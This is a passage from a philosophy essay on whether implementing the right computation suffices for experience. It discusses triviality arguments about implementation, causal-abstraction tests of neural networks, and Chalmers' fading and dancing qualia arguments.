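One reply is that we should ask what the dreamer *would* say if the block were lifted. This seems fine for a dreamer, whose nerves and muscles are intact. It is harder for someone with permanent and total paralysis, because we have to imagine reconnecting their brain through an adapter. One adapter would turn the brain's commands into the word "red", and another would turn the same commands into "blue". The correct adapter could be the one that restores the person's old connections, but a brain that had grown without a body would have none.

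Chalmers suggests moving the boundary inward, which makes the outputs patterns of activity in the motor cortex. If they have to be activity in *neurons*, a silicon brain can't produce them, and the material matters after all. If anything with the same pattern of causes and effects will do, the requirement is weak again.

His other suggestion was a CSA with no inputs or outputs. That would make the dreamer's experience depend on how the parts of the brain affect one another, which seems right. But then limits on outputs can't exclude any implementations, and the trivial ones that Brown found for finite CSAs without inputs become relevant again. So if anything makes it true that the dreamer's brain implements X and not Y, it must be something about the brain's internal organization.

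### A bucket that sells Coke

Peter Godfrey-Smith developed a triviality argument in 2009 that allows for real inputs and outputs. In *Online Papers*, he sums up the charge against functionalism as the claim that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behavior.

In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller sets out the argument using a vending machine that sells Coke for 15 cents. The machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and has three states (empty, holding 5 cents, and holding 10 cents) and three outputs (nothing, a Coke, and a Coke with 5 cents change).

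Godfrey-Smith builds the same automaton from a bucket of water:

1. Someone drops coins into the bucket, always in the same way. Each coin puts the water into a state it has never been in before.
2. The ripples disturb the air above the water in a way that depends on the coin and on the water's previous state.
3. A device at the surface responds to each disturbance with nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and change, whichever a vending machine would have given.
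4. We label each state of the water "empty", "5 cents" or "10 cents" according to the coins so far.

With up to three coins, the water can be in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states, and we can label all of them correctly. The bucket then satisfies the strong conditionals for the vending machine's automaton, with real coins going in and real drinks coming out.

The obvious objection is that the output device does all the computing. By the twentieth coin there are over a million possible disturbances, and the device needs the right response to each, which makes it a kind of lookup table. But on Godfrey-Smith's account, the device belongs to the *transducer layer*, the part of a system that connects it to its surroundings, as the retina does in a person. He argues that changing this layer could make any sufficiently complex system behave just like an intelligent agent. It would be odd if a bucket could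 get a mind this way. And if we drop the limits on inputs and outputs to accommodate isolated brains, we don't need the device at all, which makes the original pail of water in the sun a more serious problem.

Chalmers has replied to Godfrey-Smith that the physical states of a CSA's components must work properly in every combination, a requirement similar to the one he used to exclude the locked clocks. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too strict because systems age. An old brain would have to work properly with one part in a state typical of childhood, and he thinks a brain can implement a CSA without meeting that requirement. We could reduce the problem by considering only the states the parts could reach within, say, one second. The locked clocks would still fail if they ticked quickly enough, since a mismatch of a single tick produces an error.

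Godfrey-Smith concludes that functionalists can resist the argument if they limit which physical states may share a formal state. *Computation in Context* classes this as a naturalness constraint. It makes functional descriptions less independent of physical details, and many functionalists liked that independence. This seems acceptable for a theory of experience, because we can require the states grouped together *within* a silicon brain to be physically alike without requiring them to resemble anything in a human brain.

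Schiller proposes a more specific limit, which is that two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping them would not change how the system responds to later inputs. A vending machine is empty after a customer pays with three 5-cent coins, and also after one pays with a 10 and a 5. If we swapped these two physical states, the machine would work as normal. Schiller argues that swapping the corresponding states of the water would produce new ripples, so we would have to readjust the device at the surface.

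A reviewer objected that if both states already have the right dispositions, swapping them can't make a difference. This objection seems serious. If we swap the *complete* state of the water, the next coin should produce the same ripples that would have followed that state without the swap, and the device already has a response to them. The swap makes a difference only if something we left out, such as the surrounding air, also affects what happens next. The swapping constraint is objective and doesn't refer to minds, but it may exclude less than Schiller hopes.

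### States that carry too much information

Anderson and Piccinini offer a more precise condition, physical-computational equivalence, in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. A physical state has to carry the same information about the computation as the formal state it maps to, "neither more nor less". For example, we can infer from a high voltage in the left circuit of the XOR board that the first component is 1, and nothing else about the computation.

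The false implementations carry too much information:

| System | Physical state | What we can infer from it | What we can infer from the formal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's rock | s3 | It is the third interval | It is an odd-numbered interval |
| Locked clocks | Region one is at B | Both components are 1 | The first component is 1 |
| Growing memory | The first roll reads 0101 | The starting state and every step since | The first component is 1 |
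| Lookup table for Even and Odd | A place in the tree | Every input so far | Whether the number of 1s is even or odd |

Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains how the condition fits into a scheme for grading computational descriptions. A *weak* description maps physical states to formal ones so that the physical dynamics match the computation. A *robust* description also satisfies physical-computational equivalence. A *strong* description meets both conditions and also requires that an agent could use the system to compute. Anderson and Piccinini take implementation to require a robust description, and they argue that an argument like Chalmers' construction for FSAs yields only a weak one. On their account, many physical systems compute nothing, whereas Chalmers thinks every physical system implements some computation.

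This condition does better than the others so far, since it excludes all four systems in the table without mentioning minds. But the amount of information a state carries depends on which alternatives we consider possible. If the actual run were the only possible one, and we knew the time, neither the rock's physical state nor its formal state would tell us anything new, so they would be equally informative. So we need to consider a range of possible runs. The runs the laws of nature allow would be an objective choice, though it isn't obvious what probability to assign each.

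Physical-computational equivalence may also be too strict. A chip that has been working hard is warmer than an idle one, so its exact physical state carries information about its past that its stored bits don't. We have to ignore such differences, or very few computers will meet the condition. Similarly, a neuron is harder to fire again for a few milliseconds after firing, so its physical state carries more information than "firing" or "not firing". We could add a third value, "recovering", to the automaton. This might even be useful for a theory of experience, because it would help to determine how detailed the automaton should be.

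Anderson and Piccinini think consciousness probably involves physical qualities as well as computation, and they don't use the condition to defend the claim that computation is sufficient for experience. They argue that phenomenal experience exists, and that it wouldn't if conscious experience were only a matter of structure and causal powers. Kersten objects that someone can deny that phenomenal consciousness is what people take it to be without denying that consciousness exists.

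### What a mechanism is for

Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account adds a condition about purpose. *Review of Physical Computation* quotes his definition of a computing system as a mechanism "whose teleological function is performing a physical computation". A teleological function is what something is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. A physical computation manipulates "medium-independent" vehicles according to a rule. Roughly, these are things like a computer's digits, which could be voltages or holes in cards as long as the differences among them follow the rule.

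The account excludes a rock because a rock isn't for computing anything. But it wouldn't exclude a set of locked clocks that someone had built to run a brain's automaton, unless the definition of a rule or a mechanism did so. Maley argues that the account fails on both of two ways to understand medium-independence, because one makes too many things compute and the other excludes the supposed computations of neurons.

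The appeal to purpose is harder to defend for experience. Suppose a factory makes two physically identical machines. A laboratory buys one to run a model of a brain in pain, and an artist buys the other as a sculpture that gives off heat. If function depends on what makers and users want, the first machine might be in pain while the second felt nothing, even though the same things were happening inside both.

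This isn't circular if the makers' minds have some other explanation. Biological functions might come from natural selection, or from what a part contributes to keeping an organism alive, and neither requires a mind. But if functions come from selection, then an exact duplicate, formed by chance, of someone with a toothache would have no functions and therefore no toothache. The survival account has to explain why a part's contribution to survival should be relevant to whether something hurts.

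The robust mapping account doesn't entirely avoid the issue. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini add teleological function when they turn to cognition. Williams (2024) argues in *It takes two to make a view go right* that their account gives way to the mechanistic one for biological computation. A theory of experience could perhaps leave out the functions and keep the equivalence condition, since that condition is what excludes the false implementations.

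### Descriptions and representations

Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, thinks the search for such a condition is a mistake. He sees no more reason to expect a non-circular definition of implementation than of causation or knowledge. His view, descriptivism, is that a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it.

He illustrates this with an elevator. The model has four buttons and four states, such as "the door is closed and the elevator is on the first floor". To implement it, a system must have those buttons and states, reliably follow the rules for moving between them, and start on the first floor with the door open unless something interferes. A rock has no door, so it can't implement the model, however we interpret the states of its molecules.

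An elevator model works this way because the description of each state specifies what it is about. A CSA for a brain has states like [1, 0, 0, 1, ...], and Rescorla holds that such symbols have implementation conditions only because scientists interpret them. This doesn't make implementation subjective, just as deciding what "meter" means doesn't make a tree's height subjective. But it raises a problem for a theory of pain. If we interpret the CSA's states as states of neurons, a silicon brain can't implement it. If we interpret them abstractly, we still need a rule for which physical states count.

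Rescorla also accepts that it may be indeterminate whether a model's memory locations are fixed physical places or virtual ones that can move. He considers this harmless because a computer designer can stipulate what "memory location" means, but nobody can settle by stipulation whether a machine is in pain.

Semantic accounts, such as the one Shagrir defends in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, make what a system computes depend on what its states represent. They can therefore give different answers about systems with the same causal structure. For example, a machine that adds a 0 to the end of any numeral multiplies by ten in a community that counts in base ten, so 12 becomes 120, but multiplies by eight in a community that counts in base eight. This is reasonable for a calculator, but moving a machine from one community to the other shouldn't change what it experiences.

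A defender could reply that the brain's representations don't depend on anyone's conventions. Perhaps a brain state represents red because red things normally cause it. That would avoid an explicit appeal to minds, but it would make experience depend on the brain's surroundings or history, so the chance duplicate would become a problem again. If what a state represents depends instead on what its owner experiences or understands, the explanation is circular, because the owner's experience would determine the computation that is supposed to explain it.

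### Different conditions for different purposes

Sprevak has since tentatively proposed pluralism, the view that no single account of implementation has to be right everywhere. Each known way of blocking the triviality arguments has some drawback, and he aims to limit the drawbacks by letting the conditions on implementation vary from case to case.

*Computation in Context* treats implementation as relative to how we regard the system, and supports this with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards is 52 if we count cards and one if we count decks, yet counting isn't trivial, because the question specifies what to count. In computation, a *labeling scheme* plays the same part by specifying how to group a system's physical states and which formal values to give the groups. The paper takes no position on whether any scheme is privileged apart from our purposes. It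 accepts that brains might not compute under the schemes that suit digital computers, and vice versa.

Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, argues against Anderson and Piccinini that if we don't need a general rule separating legitimate counts from illegitimate ones, perhaps we don't need one for computation either. They reply that counts are objective because each way of dividing something into parts gives exactly one number, whereas the labels in triviality arguments capture nothing about a system's physical structure and dynamics.

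Even if Curtis-Trudel is right about computation in general, the comparison with cards doesn't help a theory of experience. The same cards can be counted as 52 cards or as one deck, and we can use whichever count we need. But if a silicon brain implements the automaton for pain under a neuroscientist's scheme and not under an engineer's, we can't use computational sufficiency to determine whether it is in pain until we know which scheme matters.

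## Does the same problem arise for artificial neural networks?

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of units called neurons. Researchers can read any of these numbers during a run and overwrite it with another, which nobody can do for a whole brain. But they often don't know what algorithm a trained network is running. The network's weights are the learned strengths of the connections between its neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that looking at them gives no insight into whether a network trained on a simple comparison task implements a given algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by experiment, so they face the problem of implementation in practice. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard connect this work to Chalmers' CSAs.

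### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction is a formal method for testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers align parts of the network with variables of the algorithm, intervene on both in corresponding ways, and check whether the results match.

Suppose a task presents two pairs of symbols, and the correct answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two inner variables. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, B2 is the same for the second pair, and the answer is 1 if B1 equals B2. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network for this task. Two of its neurons compare the first pair. Both are 0 if the symbols match, and one is 1 if they differ. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. We can therefore align B1 with the first two neurons and B2 with the other two.

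The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on a base input and on a donor input, then repeat the base run with one of the aligned parts overwritten by its value from the donor run:

| Run | Inputs | Neurons for B1 | Neurons for B2 | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
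| Base with donor's B2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both ordinary runs give 0, so the network can't have produced the 1 in the last row by copying either run's output. The algorithm predicts that 1 because both pairs now count as matching.

Interchange interventions make strong conditionals testable. In the last row, the neurons for B2 are in their "match" state even though the second pair of inputs doesn't match, and the correct answer for that state still follows, as a strong conditional requires. There are 16 possible inputs, so trying every base with every donor takes 256 runs per variable. The swaps also recombine the parts freely, so they would reveal the locking in Brown's clocks.

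The strictest version of the method is constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019. It gives each variable its own set of neurons, and no neuron may belong to two sets. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this a disjoint variable alignment. This requirement is close to Chalmers' independence condition, with sets of neurons in place of physical regions. It matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, two models can agree under all corresponding interventions even when the variables have no definite locations in the network.

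Interchange interventions are weaker than Chalmers' conditionals in one respect, because they use only values that some input would produce. A network could therefore pass every interchange test and still violate those conditionals in states that no input leads to.

### Recoding a layer

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the matching task, they couldn't find a constructive abstraction of the network, but they found the algorithm after *rotating* the numbers in a layer. To see how this works with two neurons, suppose their activations are x and y, and the network stores one variable in x + y and another in x − y. Neither neuron holds either variable, but we can compute the sum and the difference, replace the difference with one from another run, and convert back to x and y.

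A recoding of this kind is called an *alignment map*. It can be any invertible function from a layer's numbers to an equally long list of new coordinates. Researchers then align the variables with these coordinates. A linear map uses only weighted sums, as in the example. Most researchers use linear maps because they expect networks to store information linearly, but the definition also allows nonlinear maps.

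Some recodings are much more questionable. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with two inner wires. One holds 1 if the first pair of inputs matches. The other holds the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step, without comparing the second pair separately. But we can always work out B2, whether the second pair matches, from the two wires together. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is 0, the second pair can't match. If we count B2 as 1 whenever the wires agree, the circuit becomes the two-comparison algorithm under a recoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge a strong intuition that the circuit doesn't really implement that algorithm.

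### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, we can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images,
- different inputs put every layer into different states,
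- for every layer and every answer, some state of that layer leads to that answer without a tie,
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give one to each variable and leave a spare in every layer, and
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second is the most demanding, but Sutter and colleagues proved that, before training, it almost surely holds for transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that it holds for language models more generally.

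The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Only countably many states of a layer can come up, even if we include the effects of swaps in earlier layers. A coordinate can be any real number, and there are uncountably many of those. So there is a recoding in which *every* coordinate has a different value for every state, and each coordinate by itself records the state of the whole layer.
2. Give each variable one coordinate, and label the coordinate's values with whatever the algorithm says the variable should be.
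3. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs and usually produces a combination that no ordinary run produces. Work out what answer the algorithm would give, find an unused state of the layer from which the network gives that answer, and let the combination stand for that state. There are always unused states left, because uncountably many states lead to each answer.

Whoever constructs the map has to run the algorithm to do so, just as someone had to divide 91 by 7 to make the zero-printing machine look like a prime-tester. The construction is quite similar to Chalmers' constructions. The second condition makes every layer an input memory, and each coordinate records the whole layer, as each roll in Chalmers' growing memory recorded all the rolls. The coordinates don't have to grow, because a real number has unlimited digits. Physical computers round numbers, so the proof doesn't strictly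 apply to them.

The theorem is about algorithms that solve the same task as the network, so the threat is behaviorism rather than panpsychism. It does not show that a rock runs every program. It also starts from a network that is already divided into neurons and layers, and leaves open what makes a physical object run that network. Still, for networks as for rocks, interventions do not prevent triviality if there are no limits on how we group the states we intervene on. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to avoid triviality by replacing Putnam's passive observation of a rock with controlled experiments.

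### Results on trained and untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity and measured how often the network's answer after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction. They call this rate interchange intervention accuracy.

In one experiment, they used two algorithms for the same logical function. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but the first formula requires working out "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the second requires Q and "P or R". They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate values in particular neurons, and another to hold the second's. Linear maps could tell the networks apart, and so could maps that used the neurons as they were:

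| Network trained to use | Accuracy for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" | Accuracy for "Q and (P or R)" |
|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 100% | about 75% |
| Q and (P or R) | about 65% | about 100% |

With complex non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared for the first network, and both algorithms scored 100% for the second. The experimenters knew which algorithm each network had been trained to use, but they could no longer detect it with the unrestricted method.

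They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks B or A respectively. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of all four sizes before training, when their weights were random. On untrained networks for the matching task, accuracy was over 80%. An untrained network can't solve the task, so it doesn't meet the theorem's last condition, and the map must be supplying much of what the network lacks.

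Not every alignment worked. In the matching task, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't complex enough, because one trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those same examples. They also tested the 410-million-parameter model on sentences with names that had not appeared when they trained the map. On these sentences, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model but was still perfect on the trained one. So testing a map on new cases can reveal a difference between trained and untrained models that doesn't show up on familiar cases.

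### Which alignments would separate regions exclude?

Chalmers requires each component to have its own region, but in the proof every coordinate depends on all the neurons in its layer. If two of the algorithm's variables are in one layer, as B1 and B2 were in the hand-built network, both would need the whole layer, so the independence condition excludes the alignment. It also excludes the two-wire circuit, because we have to look at both wires to find B2, and one of them is already assigned to B1.

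Alignments that place variables in different layers are harder to exclude, because each variable could have a whole layer to itself. The algorithm for Pythia has only one inner variable, the order of the names, and we could assign it the entire middle layer as its region. But the algorithm also needs the names, and in the network they can reach the output only through that layer. The swaps in the theorem replace one coordinate and leave the record of the names in place. If we swap the whole region instead, the model will pick a name from the donor sentence when the algorithm requires one from the base sentence. Requiring that the regions recombine freely therefore excludes this alignment, even if requiring only that they be distinct does not.

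That leaves algorithms in which each layer holds a single variable and the later steps depend only on that variable. The total state then has only one component, so the automaton is really an FSA and the independence condition has nothing to separate.

Chalmers' condition also excludes the rotations. If one variable is x + y and another is x − y, both depend on both neurons. But rotations are often the best evidence researchers have that a trained network uses an algorithm. Sprevak's example of a computer that stores its components as vibrations of different frequencies in one place raised the same difficulty. Applying the condition to neurons blocks much of the trivialization but rejects some alignments that look genuine. If we apply it to coordinates instead, it blocks almost nothing, because the coordinates in the theorem never overlap.

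### Limits on the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are inclined to keep the permissive definition of implementation anyway. They hold that a causal explanation should let us control a system and work out what it would do if things were different, and even a gerrymandered alignment does that. The proof in effect gives a method for finding the interventions that make the network behave as the algorithm specifies. They deny only that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation, since a good one should also let us predict what happens in new cases. If we think a child does the matching task with shapes and faces by using the two-comparison algorithm, we expect the child to manage with arrows too. An alignment that has little to do with how the system itself works gives us no reason to make such a prediction.

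This answer is reasonable for interpretability, the theorem's subject, but less useful for a theory of experience. If implementing an algorithm were enough for pain, a network that implemented it only under a gerrymandered map would be in pain, no matter how little the map explained. A defender of sufficiency could instead define implementation so that a map must also work on new inputs. This would exclude the map that failed on unfamiliar names, but not the theorem's map, which covers every possible input from the start. To exclude that map, we have to object to its complexity.

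Several later papers propose limits on the map itself:

- *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations with linear maps that cannot magnify the numbers they act on.
- *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) trains alignments whose swaps keep the network close to states it reaches by itself. This seems to target the right step of the proof, which relies on sending mixed combinations to any unused state that gives the desired answer.
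- *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends grouping variables into disjoint sets, penalizing maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that these measures reduce gerrymandering without eliminating it. The theorem already allows for swaps of several variables, so the last measure would not stop its map.

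The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. For Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training, which suggests that they were detecting something real. But researchers have trained small networks that store sequences non-linearly, and a linear map would miss what those networks do. The limit is even harder to defend in an account of experience, because it could exclude a silicon brain with an encrypted memory, as a ban on grouping unlike states would.

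## Why would implementing the right automaton produce experience, even in a simulated brain?

Even with a perfect account of implementation, we would know which automata a brain implements but not why implementing one of them would produce an experience such as pain. Chalmers therefore needs a further premise, that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of.

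### Causal topology

Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its *causal topology*. It leaves out what the parts are made of and the means by which they influence one another. A system has a causal topology at many levels. For example, we can divide a brain into two hemispheres or into billions of neurons. Chalmers is concerned with a level fine enough to determine how the system behaves, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or a coarser one.

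A property is an *organizational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves causal topology. Such changes can include moving or stretching the system, replacing a neuron with a chip that gives the same responses, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. Few properties survive all such changes. An airplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air, but it isn't flying. Replacing the toothpaste in a tube with peanut butter can also preserve causal topology, but the result is no longer a tube of toothpaste.

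Causal topology consists of exactly what a CSA specifies, namely parts, their possible states and their dependence on one another, so Chalmers treats the CSA as its formal version. His argument for computational sufficiency is then:

1. We can specify a brain's fine-grained causal topology as a CSA.
2. Anything that implements this CSA has the same causal topology.
3. Experience is an organizational invariant.
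4. So anything that implements the CSA, and is in the corresponding state, has the same experiences as the brain.

The clause about states is needed because a sleeping twin could have the same organization as someone awake without sharing their experiences. The second premise is true only on a definition of implementation that excludes Brown's locked clocks, which satisfy the 1996 definition as written but don't have the automaton's causal topology.

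The third premise is easy to defend for psychological states such as learning, if their causal roles define them. Chalmers makes an exception for states like knowledge, which depend partly on the environment. For experiences the premise needs an argument, and intuitions about strange cases don't provide one. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to work like a brain, and found it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that 10^11 neurons do produce a mind, though that seems just as bizarre.

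### Fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tries to break this stand-off with two thought experiments. *Qualia* are the properties of experience, such as the way red looks. In each experiment, he assumes that experience is not an organizational invariant and derives a conclusion that is hard to believe.

The fading argument is about systems that supposedly have no experience at all:

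1. Suppose Robot has the same fine-grained organization as you, but has silicon chips instead of neurons and no experience.
2. We can get from you to Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job. When two neighboring neurons are both silicon, we connect the chips directly.
3. Everyone in the series behaves as you do. The first has your experiences and the last has none, so experience either disappears at a single replacement or fades along the way.
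4. If it disappeared suddenly, we could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules. No known fundamental law has a jump of this kind.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle has only faint experiences. Call him Joe, and put him at a basketball game. He talks about the bright red uniforms while experiencing a pale pink, and complains of a throbbing headache while feeling a mild twinge.
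6. Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. This is very implausible, so it is also implausible that Robot has no experience.

The last step is about what Joe believes as well as what he says. Chalmers relies on a functional view of judgment, on which Joe judges that he sees bright red if he has the inner state that plays the role of that judgment. Joe has that state because he has the same organization as you. Chalmers also assumes that conscious, rational beings generally judge their own experiences correctly when nothing is distracting them.

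That assumption is the weak point, because our evidence for it comes from people with ordinary brains. Somebody who thinks silicon cannot support experience has reason to expect the assumption to fail in a brain that is half silicon, and already thinks Robot's reports are all false. Chalmers finds Robot's case less troubling because, in a sense, nobody is there to be mistaken. It is also unclear what faint experience would be like, since pale pink seems to be a different experience from bright red rather than a smaller amount of experience.

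Chalmers doesn't claim to have a proof. He compares the case to Schrödinger's cat, which did not refute any interpretation of quantum mechanics but is something every interpretation has to deal with. (Bishop has since used a fading argument of his own *against* computational accounts of experience.)

### Dancing qualia

Fading doesn't deal as well with a Robot that has vivid experiences of the wrong kind, such as seeing blue where you see red. The dancing argument covers both cases:

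1. Suppose two systems have the same causal topology but different experiences, because one has neurons and the other has silicon.
2. Turn the first into the second in stages, each replacing less than ten percent of the system. At least two neighboring stages must have different experiences.
3. Take the earlier of these two stages. Next to the neural circuit that is about to go, install its silicon replacement, with a switch between them.
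4. Flip the switch. By hypothesis, the experience changes, say from bright red to bright blue.
5. The causal topology has stayed the same, so the system's functional states and dispositions to behave have too. It will not say or do anything it would not have done otherwise.
6. Flip the switch back and forth. Red and blue alternate, and the system never notices.

Chalmers regards this as absurd because he holds that if our experiences change, we can potentially notice in a way that makes some causal difference. The size of the stages matters, because if we replaced one neuron at a time, neighboring stages might differ so little that nobody would expect to notice.

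The argument's main assumption is that noticing a change in experience is a functional state. If it is, the system can't notice the change, because no functional state has changed. If noticing is something else, the system might think that something odd has just happened, but the thought couldn't affect anything it does. Searle imagined a patient in this position, who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers thinks a system whose causal topology hasn't changed couldn't have such a wish, unless wishes occur outside the physical world.

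Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doubts that an unnoticed change in experience would be absurd. If what passes from the back of the brain to the front stays exactly the same, he finds it quite possible that introspection would miss the change. This is reasonable if introspection is one part of the brain monitoring another, because a monitor can't detect a change that doesn't reach it.

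The argument may also prove too much. Suppose the replacement circuit is a lookup table that sends out the right signals after every possible history of incoming ones. It is organized nothing like the neural circuit inside, so organizational invariance doesn't apply to it. But the person would still say the same things after we flipped the switch. If a change in experience that nobody could report is absurd, the table must leave the experience unchanged. By replacing larger parts of the brain with larger tables, we would eventually reach a giant lookup table with a human being's experiences, which is the near-behaviorist result that Chalmers wanted to avoid.

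Chalmers could reply that the table changes what happens inside the circuit, and that noticing might partly consist in what happens there. But then the only absurdity left is a change in experience with no functional change at all, which anyone who rejects organizational invariance already believes is possible.

### Natural and logical necessity

Chalmers accepts that a silicon duplicate with no experience may be *logically* possible, because the idea seems to contain no contradiction. But he denies that it is *naturally* possible, or compatible with the laws of nature. We can also describe a world without relativity, but that isn't evidence against Einstein's theory. In a footnote added to "A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition" in 2011, Chalmers says that computational sufficiency must be a natural necessity to fit his other views on consciousness. He calls this position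 a "nonreductive functionalism" in the abstract of the 1995 paper.

This makes invariance a more modest claim than it may seem. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that invariance would still be true if only neurons and similar cells could support the right organization, so that every conscious system the laws of nature allow was made of them.

Chalmers' exponentially growing memory could be a problem for the claim that implementing the right automaton logically guarantees experience. If the claim is instead that the laws of nature make such an automaton produce experience, the memory is a problem only if those laws allow it to exist.

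Physical systems probably don't have enough memory to store these strings, and the limited matter in the universe is only part of the reason. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that can take part in a process grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed, while the length of the strings grows exponentially and soon exceeds what that volume can hold. For an automaton with 86 billion components and one step per millisecond, light travels about 2,400 kilometers in eight steps. To fit a single component's string within that distance, the memory would have to store more than 10^60 symbols per cubic meter, while solid rock has about 10^29 atoms per cubic meter.

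Someone who thinks that being in pain *just is* running a certain computation can't use this defense, because on that view a case of one without the other is incoherent. The defense also doesn't help anyone with the locked clocks, which are physically possible, so Chalmers still needs to require that the parts recombine freely.

### Simulated flight doesn't fly

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, accepts that a computer can model almost any causal system, including a brain. But a simulated plane doesn't fly, and a simulated furnace can't heat a real house. A synthetic heart can pump blood, while a computational heart only manipulates symbols that we interpret as blood. The computer has its own causal structure, but Harnad thinks it is the wrong one. His argument suggests that a simulated brain wouldn't produce experience either.

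Chalmers can agree that a simulated plane, furnace or heart doesn't do what the real one does. A simulation reproduces only organizational invariants, and neither flying nor pumping blood is one, because flying requires height above the ground and pumping blood requires blood. If experience is an organizational invariant, a simulation with the brain's causal topology has experiences, just as a simulation of a sorting procedure really sorts.

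The examples therefore can't decide the matter by themselves, and Harnad's more important point is about why we find them obvious. Anyone can see that nothing moves in a simulated solar system. But only the person who has a feeling can observe it, so if a simulated brain lacked feelings, nothing would seem to be missing from outside. Harnad suggests that feeling could be a dynamical property, like moving or heating, that depends on the right physical processes, which need not be the brain's own.

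Harnad also thinks the dancing qualia argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Chalmers stipulates that the two circuits have the same effects on everything the system does. If only one of them supports feeling, the system will still say "I am feeling" with either circuit switched in, and one of those reports will be false. In Harnad's view, the system's failure to report a change follows from the stipulation, so it is no evidence that the feeling stayed the same.

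This is fair, because the stipulation alone doesn't show that experience is invariant. Chalmers also needs the principle that people can notice changes in their experience. But to reject that principle, Harnad has to allow that someone's entire mental life could stop in the middle of a sentence and start again a minute later without the person ever being able to find out.

### Firing without metabolism

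A chip that fires whenever a neuron would have fired leaves out nearly everything the neuron does to stay alive. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* argues that this matters because thinking and computing require energy, and unavoidable tradeoffs between energy and information undermine the idea that the material is irrelevant.

If a neuron's metabolism affects when it fires, Chalmers can include it by adding components for the cell's energy supply to the CSA. The chip would then have to reproduce their influence. *Is the mind a program?* similarly argues that a brain simulation representing only firing works only if we can predict later firing from earlier firing, without the biophysical details it omits. The essay also estimates that no classical computer on Earth could simulate a brain in enough detail to include its biophysics. But a comment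 on *No software/hardware separation in the brain* suggests that leaving out ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, might only remove a source of error. Whether such details matter is an empirical question about brains, and Chalmers' argument can accommodate either answer.

The view that metabolism matters to experience even where it makes no difference to firing is harder to accommodate. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Google DeepMind researcher Lerchner (2026) gives a general reason for such a view. He distinguishes simulation, the mimicry of behavior alone, from instantiation, which depends on a system's intrinsic physical constitution. On his account, a chip that copies a neuron's firing profile but omits its metabolism reproduces the neuron's behavior without its constitution. Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, but he argues that if an artificial system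 were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution and not its program.

To accept that experience depends on a neuron's constitution, we need some account of which features of that constitution matter. A neuron has a certain mass and color, but we don't expect either to affect whether someone has a headache. Lerchner's main argument depends on the claim that computation exists only relative to an experiencing "mapmaker", not on metabolism.

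### A brain on a digital computer

So far the replacement parts have been chips wired together like neurons. An ordinary computer simulating a brain is wired differently. It stores a number for each neuron, and a processor updates these numbers, perhaps one at a time.

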